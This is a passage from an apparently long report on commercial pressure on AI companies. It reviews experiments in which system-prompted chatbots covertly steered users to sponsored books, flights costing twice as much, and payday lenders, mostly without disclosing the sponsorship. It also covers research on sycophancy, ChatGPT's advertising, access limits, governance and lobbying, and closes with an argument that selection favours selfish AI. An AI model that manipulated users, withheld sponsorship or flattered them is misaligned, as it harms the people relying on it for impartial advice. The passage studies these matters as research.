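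El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, so part of the increase may come from extra training rather than from competition, where the model learns to copy winners. Their results also depended on the audience. When they replaced the characters with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

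The gain in sales carried over to real people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the trained version. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, but had no way to check the claims. A shopper who buys a "silicone" watch case that turns out to be something else can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims in ways their simulated ones did not.

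When the researchers tried to repeat the election training on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs.

### Chatbots with instructions to promote certain books

A company can instruct its chatbot to sell things without retraining it. AI models are already good at writing advertisements. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants preferred AI-written advertisements to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. But people know that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, whereas they may expect impartial advice from a chatbot.

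Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot could exploit that expectation. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, while others talked to one of five leading models of the time, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

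| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

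The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants scored zero, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot thought it had steered them.

Picking at random would have produced a sponsored choice 20% of the time, so moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and it was the sales talk that caused the effect. The five models did not differ significantly, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one company's product.

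The models rarely lied outright. They praised sponsored books in glowing terms far more often than unsponsored ones, which they described flatly or with caveats. Conversations with more caveats about unsponsored books were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. But the models picked their tactics as each conversation went along, so we can't be sure that the caveats caused the choice.

The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, although the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the two groups two weeks apart, with the group that saw labels second, so the groups may have differed slightly.

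After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. But about two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so participants may have been easy to steer because they didn't much want any of the books.

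The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by an insignificant 1 point in the search group. Meguellati and colleagues describe a similar result from other researchers, who found that people often missed advertisements inside a chatbot's answers but trusted the chatbot less once they learned about them. A company that values its reputation therefore has a reason either to avoid steering its users or to hide the steering from them.

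The participants who followed the chatbot's advice probably lost little, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were, on average, as good as the others. The search engine is also a weak comparison, because it doesn't argue for a book as the chatbot does. A human bookseller working on commission might have persuaded as many people, but the experiment did not include one.

### Recommending a flight at twice the price

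In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as travel assistants. They used the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins, to suggest that the models favour certain airlines. The user then asked for a flight, and the option from a sponsoring airline cost about twice as much as the cheap alternative.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

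The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objected that the cheapest flight is not always the best, and that a more expensive ticket can be worth it on a long route such as New York to Mumbai. That is true of real flights, but differences in airline quality can't explain the pattern in the experiment, because the schedules were similar and the researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial.

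The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off (64.1%) than to people who seemed poor (48.6%). This resembles price discrimination, though nobody had asked the models to do it.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. When the models mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight as better than the one the user wanted, but it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so a check for false claims would miss most of these problems.

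When the system prompt told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended sponsored flights less often, although many did not stop completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended them more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A company that wanted an honest assistant would therefore have to test whether its instruction worked.

### What a user can do about it

A month later, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them open-weight and two from OpenAI. They found much the same behaviour, then tried adding a short request to the user's message:

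| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

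The most effective request specifies which flight to choose, so its success is unsurprising. But the request to ignore sponsors worked nearly as well without mentioning price. On GPT-4o, the company's own instruction to serve only the customer lowered the rate from 45% to 26%, and the user's request for a table lowered it more.

But users will ask only if they suspect something, and most participants in the book experiment did not. Comparing products is also harder when they differ in more than price. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit how much a sponsored chatbot can overcharge, as they did for airfares.

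The results for harmful products are less encouraging. In another test, the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended such a lender 71% of the time. When Maier and colleagues replicated the test, the open-weight models promoted one in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. They counted any reply that contained certain names or phrases, such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also count as promotion. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the result by less than 2%.

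The researchers argue that a person in distress can't be expected to compare offers, so only better safety training would help. That may be right, but they tested user requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether asking for a neutral table would also have kept payday lenders out of the answers.

All of these percentages depend partly on the grader, usually another AI model that decides whether each reply recommended the sponsored option. When Maier and colleagues had three different models grade the same replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71%, depending on the grader. The effect of the user requests hardly changed, so that result is more reliable than any single estimate of how often models steer people.

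### Who decides that a chatbot sells

The models in the book and flight experiments promoted products because they were instructed to. When Salvi and colleagues placed sponsored books first in the list but gave no instruction to persuade, the models described those books no more warmly than the others. The company's potential earnings also had little effect on the models' recommendations. Maier and colleagues found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

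So current models don't seem to favor the profit of the company that runs them on their own. They follow the company's suggestions, with some allowance for what the user can afford. The company therefore decides whether they put its profit first, and it can act on that decision with almost no work or expense. It only has to add a sentence to the system prompt, which its users never see, whereas a seed company needed years of breeding to make saved seed yield less, and the Phoebus cartel needed a laboratory and a system of fines to shorten the lives of light bulbs.

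OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, but the experiments described here are not evidence that OpenAI or any other company instructs its models to steer users. The experiments also didn't let users switch to another chatbot. If they could switch, a company that steers users might lose them to a rival that doesn't. But if users can't tell they are being steered, the company could earn more without losing customers, and might then outspend its more honest rivals. The low detection scores make the second outcome more plausible, but testing it would require several competing chatbots and users who return over months.

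### Whether users prefer to be flattered

A model can also benefit a company at its users' expense without any sponsor, by agreeing with users and flattering them when an independent judgement would serve them better. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. If people prefer flattering models, companies that train on users' ratings will tend to produce them, even unintentionally. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people too much.

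Some experiments find that people prefer AI that flatters or supports them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering answers about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots: one that supported their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

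Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the Facebook experiment in which people who left the site were slightly happier, and both results suggest that people may choose a product that does them no good.

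Other studies suggest that demand for flattery is limited. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Even the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for whatever the person was inclined to do than against it. People rated a version instructed to be more flattering as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, found no significant difference between users' ratings of an ordinary model and their ratings of more flattering versions.

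These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that refused to take sides, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with one that was already on the user's side. People may like some validation and tire of more, in which case a company gains by supplying a moderate amount and loses by supplying too much. The subject probably matters too, since people may want support when they are upset about a relationship but want to be right when they are deciding how to invest.

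People's apparent preference for flattery may partly be a preference for good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people compared moral advice with versions that used more receptive wording but reached the same judgement. For advice that humans had written, they preferred the receptive version by an average of one point on a scale from −2 to +2. A company could satisfy that preference without telling people they are right when they are wrong.

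The user ratings that many chatbots learn from don't consistently reward flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of such ratings. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the gap was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on these ratings would push a model toward flattery in some situations and hardly at all in others.

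Even a flattering chatbot can improve people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected the opposite. This was apparently because the chatbot passed on useful facts and some opposing arguments along with the validation. A more flattering version weakened the effect but did not leave people further apart than those who had used no chatbot.

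None of these studies measured whether people pay for a flattering chatbot or switch to one. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to observing the market by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found no rise in flattery over time, and their extra-flattering version was much more flattering than the companies' models. This counts against the idea that competition is steadily making chatbots more flattering. But all 60 messages concerned the experiment's decision tasks, so the comparison could have missed a rise in flattery in conversations about personal troubles, where people seem to prefer it most strongly.

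## AI companies observed: revenue, access and ownership

Observing AI companies shows how they behave when real money is at stake, which experiments on their models do not. But there are only a few of these companies, they keep most of their reasons private, and nobody can see what ChatGPT would have become without advertising. It is therefore easier to show that a company broke a promise than to establish a tendency.

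### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described advertising combined with AI as "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements anyway. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

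- Advertising supports OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Advertisers never see people's conversations.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and can always avoid ads in some way, including by paying.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust before revenue.

The ad test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

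Early advertisers could not spend their budgets because ChatGPT showed too few ads. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* describes how OpenAI then quickly extended ads to people who were not logged in. By 31 August, advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, finance chief Sarah Friar said in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures scale up a short period to a full year, so the last one may partly reflect Christmas shopping.

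### How the system picks an ad

When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe, one system writes the answer and another looks for an ad to put below it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the second system in roughly these steps:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find ads that might match.
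2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant, duplicated or over budget.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check drops any ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a user asks for a recipe. A meal-kit company bids $3 a click and scores 0.9 for relevance, while a car insurer bids $5 and scores 0.4. The meal-kit company wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9 = $2.22 a click. An irrelevant advertiser has to bid much more to win, which gives users some protection. But if the score depends partly on how likely people are to click, it favors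 tempting ads as well as useful ones.

Most ad campaigns on ChatGPT now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. That gives OpenAI less reason than a social network has to keep people online for longer, and more reason to want conversations about things people might buy. The January promise about time spent doesn't cover this second incentive.

OpenAI keeps its advertising models and code separate from the ones that generate answers. AI Beat (2026) reports that ads and answers reach the browser in the same data stream, but separate systems could still produce them.

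### What outsiders can verify

Emma Lurie and three colleagues published the first outside audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

The audit also found that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. If that rate held over a gap of $50,000, the odds would be about 64% lower in the richer neighbourhood (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The researchers could not tell whether the cause was advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated people talked about.

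Showing ads separately from answers does not prove that the answers are independent. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, put more than 50,000 commercial questions to ChatGPT and saw ads on about 26% of them. If payment bought favourable answers, advertisers should appear in the answers often. But ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of cases, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. This is mildly reassuring, but an answer can favour a company without citing it, and nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited these companies if they had not advertised.

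A better test would ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, then compare the change in its answers about that company with the change for similar companies that never advertise. This could reveal favouritism toward particular advertisers, but not a general bias toward recommending purchases, which would affect every company alike. To rule out that bias, an auditor would need to see the system prompt and the training rewards, which OpenAI does not make public.

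In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. People who click a business's ad can talk to a chatbot that speaks for that business. This is consistent with the January principles, because ChatGPT's own answers stay separate. The format also resembles the labelled sales chatbot in the book experiment, which still got more than half of its users to pick a sponsored title.

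### Who pays for the free service

Advertising is still small beside OpenAI's other income and its costs. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). Advertising was therefore about 4% of the total before the holidays. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026), which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

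OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI's quarterly loss is about $9 per weekly user, while advertising brings in about 63 cents per user a quarter, even at the Cyber Monday rate. Investors cover the difference, but not all of it subsidizes today's users, since a large part of the spending goes to developing future models.

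A company that loses this much is not extracting much from its users overall, but it cannot keep losing money indefinitely. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI projected in 2025 that it would need about $200 billion in revenue to make a profit in 2030. That is four times its present rate. Under Cory Doctorow's account of platform decline, terms will worsen once people depend on the service. So far, OpenAI has added ads to the free plan, but users can still refuse them.

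Advertising can also give a company a reason to improve its free plan. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a monopoly chatbot provider, better answers make the ads beside them more valuable, but a better free plan also reduces what subscribers will pay to avoid ads.

Suppose a company has 95 free users and 5 subscribers. Each subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 and the free one at $10, so the company can charge $20. If it improves the free plan until subscribers value it at $15, it has to cut the price to $15 and loses $25 in subscription revenue. Without ads, this loss is a good reason to keep the free plan poor, as with IBM's slowed-down printer. With ads, the improvement covers this loss if each free user brings in an extra 27 cents, ignoring the cost of the better service.

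### What rivals have chosen

In January, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). It was already selling ads beside the AI answers in its search engine, and had extended them to 11 more countries a month earlier. In February, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and bought Super Bowl commercials to publicize the promise. The search company Perplexity, which had tested ads, dropped them the same month, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, on the anonymous website chatgptads-info.pages.dev.

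These choices follow from how each company earns money at least as much as from its principles. Google can pay for Gemini with revenue from search advertising. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, so it loses less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's refusal is probably temporary.

There is no sign that advertising has driven large numbers of users from ChatGPT to Gemini. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half in the year to October 2026, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. Gemini's monthly users grew by a similar proportion, from 650 million to 1 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026). Many other things changed in that year, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of advertising. In an earlier Forrester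 survey, 83% of 409 users said they would keep using free chatbots that carried ads.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's clearest case of unintended commercial selection was a model update unrelated to ads. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. People soon posted examples of the new version praising absurd business ideas and applauding a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

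OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. In small trials, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the metrics and released it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trials had also been more likely to return the next day.

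This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting a model that flattered users. OpenAI chose the version using a measure of approval, much as the location of petrol stations determined which travellers survived in Alchian's example. The company corrected it quickly because the flattery was blatant enough for people to share screenshots. A milder version might have remained in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained about losing the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers.

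According to the same New York Times article, ChatGPT's managers set a goal in October 2025 of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal and still truthfully say that it does not optimise for time spent.

### Why some people cannot use the best models

Four kinds of limits on access to AI are now in force. They look alike from outside, whatever their cause, and some have more than one cause.

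Commercial limits protect a company from rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing models, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). This technique, called distillation, trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a more drastic Anthropic policy, under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. This was close to a pure case of damaging a product, and worse than IBM's printer in one respect, because the customers would not have known. Anthropic could argue that distillation also helps rivals with weaker safeguards, but that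 would not explain the secrecy toward ordinary researchers.

Safety limits keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Governments also limit access to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both events.

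The fourth cause is a chip shortage. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to the research firm IDC (cited in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). A company without enough chips has to ration its service or raise its price.

Each cause should leave different traces:

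| Limit | Apparent cause | What an observer should see if that is the real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training rivals with a model's answers | Commercial | It covers harmless competitors, and the company drops it once the model is no longer worth copying |
| Pause on releasing new models | Safety | The company loses sales, says what would end the pause, and lets outsiders check the danger |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June | Government | It starts and ends with official decisions, and the company would rather sell |
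| Caps on how much people can use | Chip shortage | Caps loosen when new data centres open, and rivals with spare chips have looser ones |

Anthropic's pause passes the first part of the safety test, because the company is giving up sales of products it could release. It also named a condition for ending the pause, but Anthropic itself judges whether the filters are good enough. Amodei also said that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

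A safety limit can also bring a commercial advantage. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. A company that withholds such a model can still use it to write code or design a successor, while competitors cannot. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities reduces that advantage slightly. A more convincing test would be whether a company avoids using a model internally for as long as it withholds it from customers.

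### Free plans and open-weight models

Ordinary access to AI is not scarce. More than a billion people use it, most of them without paying. In January Friar defended ads on these grounds, saying that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Few drug companies have ever served so many people for free. Access to the best models is more limited, and if AI keeps improving quickly, waiting some months for them could matter more than it did with earlier technologies.

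Open-weight models limit how long any company can charge a premium for having a more capable model. The best ones are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Once a capability appears in an open-weight model, no company can withdraw it or add ads to every copy. Users of these models are roughly in the position of rice farmers who could replant IR8, except that the hardware for a large model costs far more than the seed for a field.

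The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. Their makers depend on several things that could change:

- Access to American models. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American companies manage to stop distillation, the gap may widen.
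- Computing power. One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.
- Permission. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.
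- A commercial reason to give models away. AI developers can profit from cloud services, much as server makers do from Linux. If they could earn more by charging for the model itself, they might stop releasing it.

Konwinski wants a publicly and charitably funded "research commons" with enough computing power to work near the frontier. As a co-founder of companies that build on other people's models, he stands to gain from open access. But the public's main alternative to proprietary AI now depends on the business plans of a few Chinese firms, and his proposal would address that weakness.

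### OpenAI's changing structure

Some AI companies have tried to restrain commercial pressure through their legal structure. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. A non-profit cannot sell shares, and training large models soon required more money than donors gave. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The cap was a direct limit on extraction, though a very high one. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that.

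In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on everything above the cap in exchange for about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises enough. The foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI becomes moderately successful, but the public may have given up a great deal if AI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected.

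The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. But at the time of the change, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

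The first public test of the non-profit's control over OpenAI came in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had left. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, because the employees, whose shares were about to become very valuable, could take the company's work elsewhere.

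The non-profit fared better in the second test. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. The non-profit form blocked this change only because charity law gave public officials a say. As far as is publicly known, the foundation has not blocked any product or source of revenue, including the ads that Altman once disliked.

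### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. On 26 October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, under a structure that divides control between two groups (Fortune, October 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by a company of their own.

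Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The vote lapses only if the holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power over the board has no end date, but it can be amended.

Outside shareholders therefore have almost no say, and could not force Anthropic to sell ads or end the November pause. This removes one route to commercial capture but leaves the company dependent on the judgement of the founders and trustees. Amodei, not the trust, announced the pause, and no public dispute has shown whether the trustees would overrule the founders. The trustees' formal power to choose most of the directors is considerable, as was the OpenAI board's formal power in 2023.

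Investors also have influence without votes, because a company that spends more than it earns needs outside funding and they can refuse to provide it. Neither structure exempts a company from competing for chips and staff. By Alchian's reasoning, if restraint makes a company much less profitable than its rivals, a public-spirited board may be able to choose only how the company loses to them. These structures will therefore matter most where restraint does not reduce profits much.

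### Lobbying and the new state laws

Regulatory capture is the fourth part of the commercial-capture claim. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the standard account, argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule would bring five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million people $10 each. Society would lose $500 million overall, but each company will pay lobbyists to get the rule, while hardly any citizen will spend time opposing it to save $10.

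Stigler's examples included weight limits on lorries in the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. Road damage could not explain the difference. Stigler expected established firms to seek rules of this kind, especially rules that kept out newcomers.

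Altman seemed to fit the prediction in 2023, when he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Much of the industry has since spent money to prevent regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of large models liable for some catastrophic harms, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. It campaigned for a single, light national standard in place of state laws.

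Three states have legislated all the same. The main provisions appear in The Paypers (November 2026), *New York RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster (July 2026), *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*:

| State | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
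| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws look different from the lorry limits Stigler described. New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens established companies but not newcomers. The industry also failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

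Lobbying more plausibly weakened the laws. SB 53 requires disclosure instead of the liability SB 1047 would have imposed. New York's legislature set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor signed the law only after legislators agreed to cut that to $1 million, about what OpenAI earns in ten minutes. The leading companies were also already publishing safety frameworks, so much of what the laws require meant little change for them. The Illinois audits go further, because a company is no longer the only judge of whether it follows its own rules.

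The industry is also divided, which makes it harder for any one company to capture the rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation and opposes Leading the Future's candidates. Its support for regulation may be sincere, but Anthropic is known for caution and also benefits when the law requires its rivals to be cautious. Under the report's opening test for capture, Anthropic's support would count against the law only if a rule less favourable to the company would have protected the public equally well, and nobody has identified such a rule.

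The federal government has moved closer to the licensing that Altman first proposed. An order of June 2026 calls for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary in name but, according to Lawfare's analysis, a licensing system in practice. The first company to lose sales was Anthropic, one of the largest, although Stigler would have expected established firms to profit from such a system. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the scheme (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell which companies asked for the scheme or whether officials treat them alike.

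## Arguments about whether far more capable AI would face the same pressures

Today's AI companies sell systems that people direct, and most of their customers earn their money by working. Far more capable AI could change both conditions. Nobody has observed an economy with such AI, so the evidence consists of arguments and mathematical models. These show what would follow from certain assumptions, some of which we can check against existing technologies.

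### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued that competition will tend to produce selfish AI:

1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, whose later generations resemble earlier ones, and whose variants spread at different rates.
2. AI systems meet these conditions, because companies build many kinds, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.
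3. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, which here means spreading at the expense of others, with or without any intention to.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that could counteract selection.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

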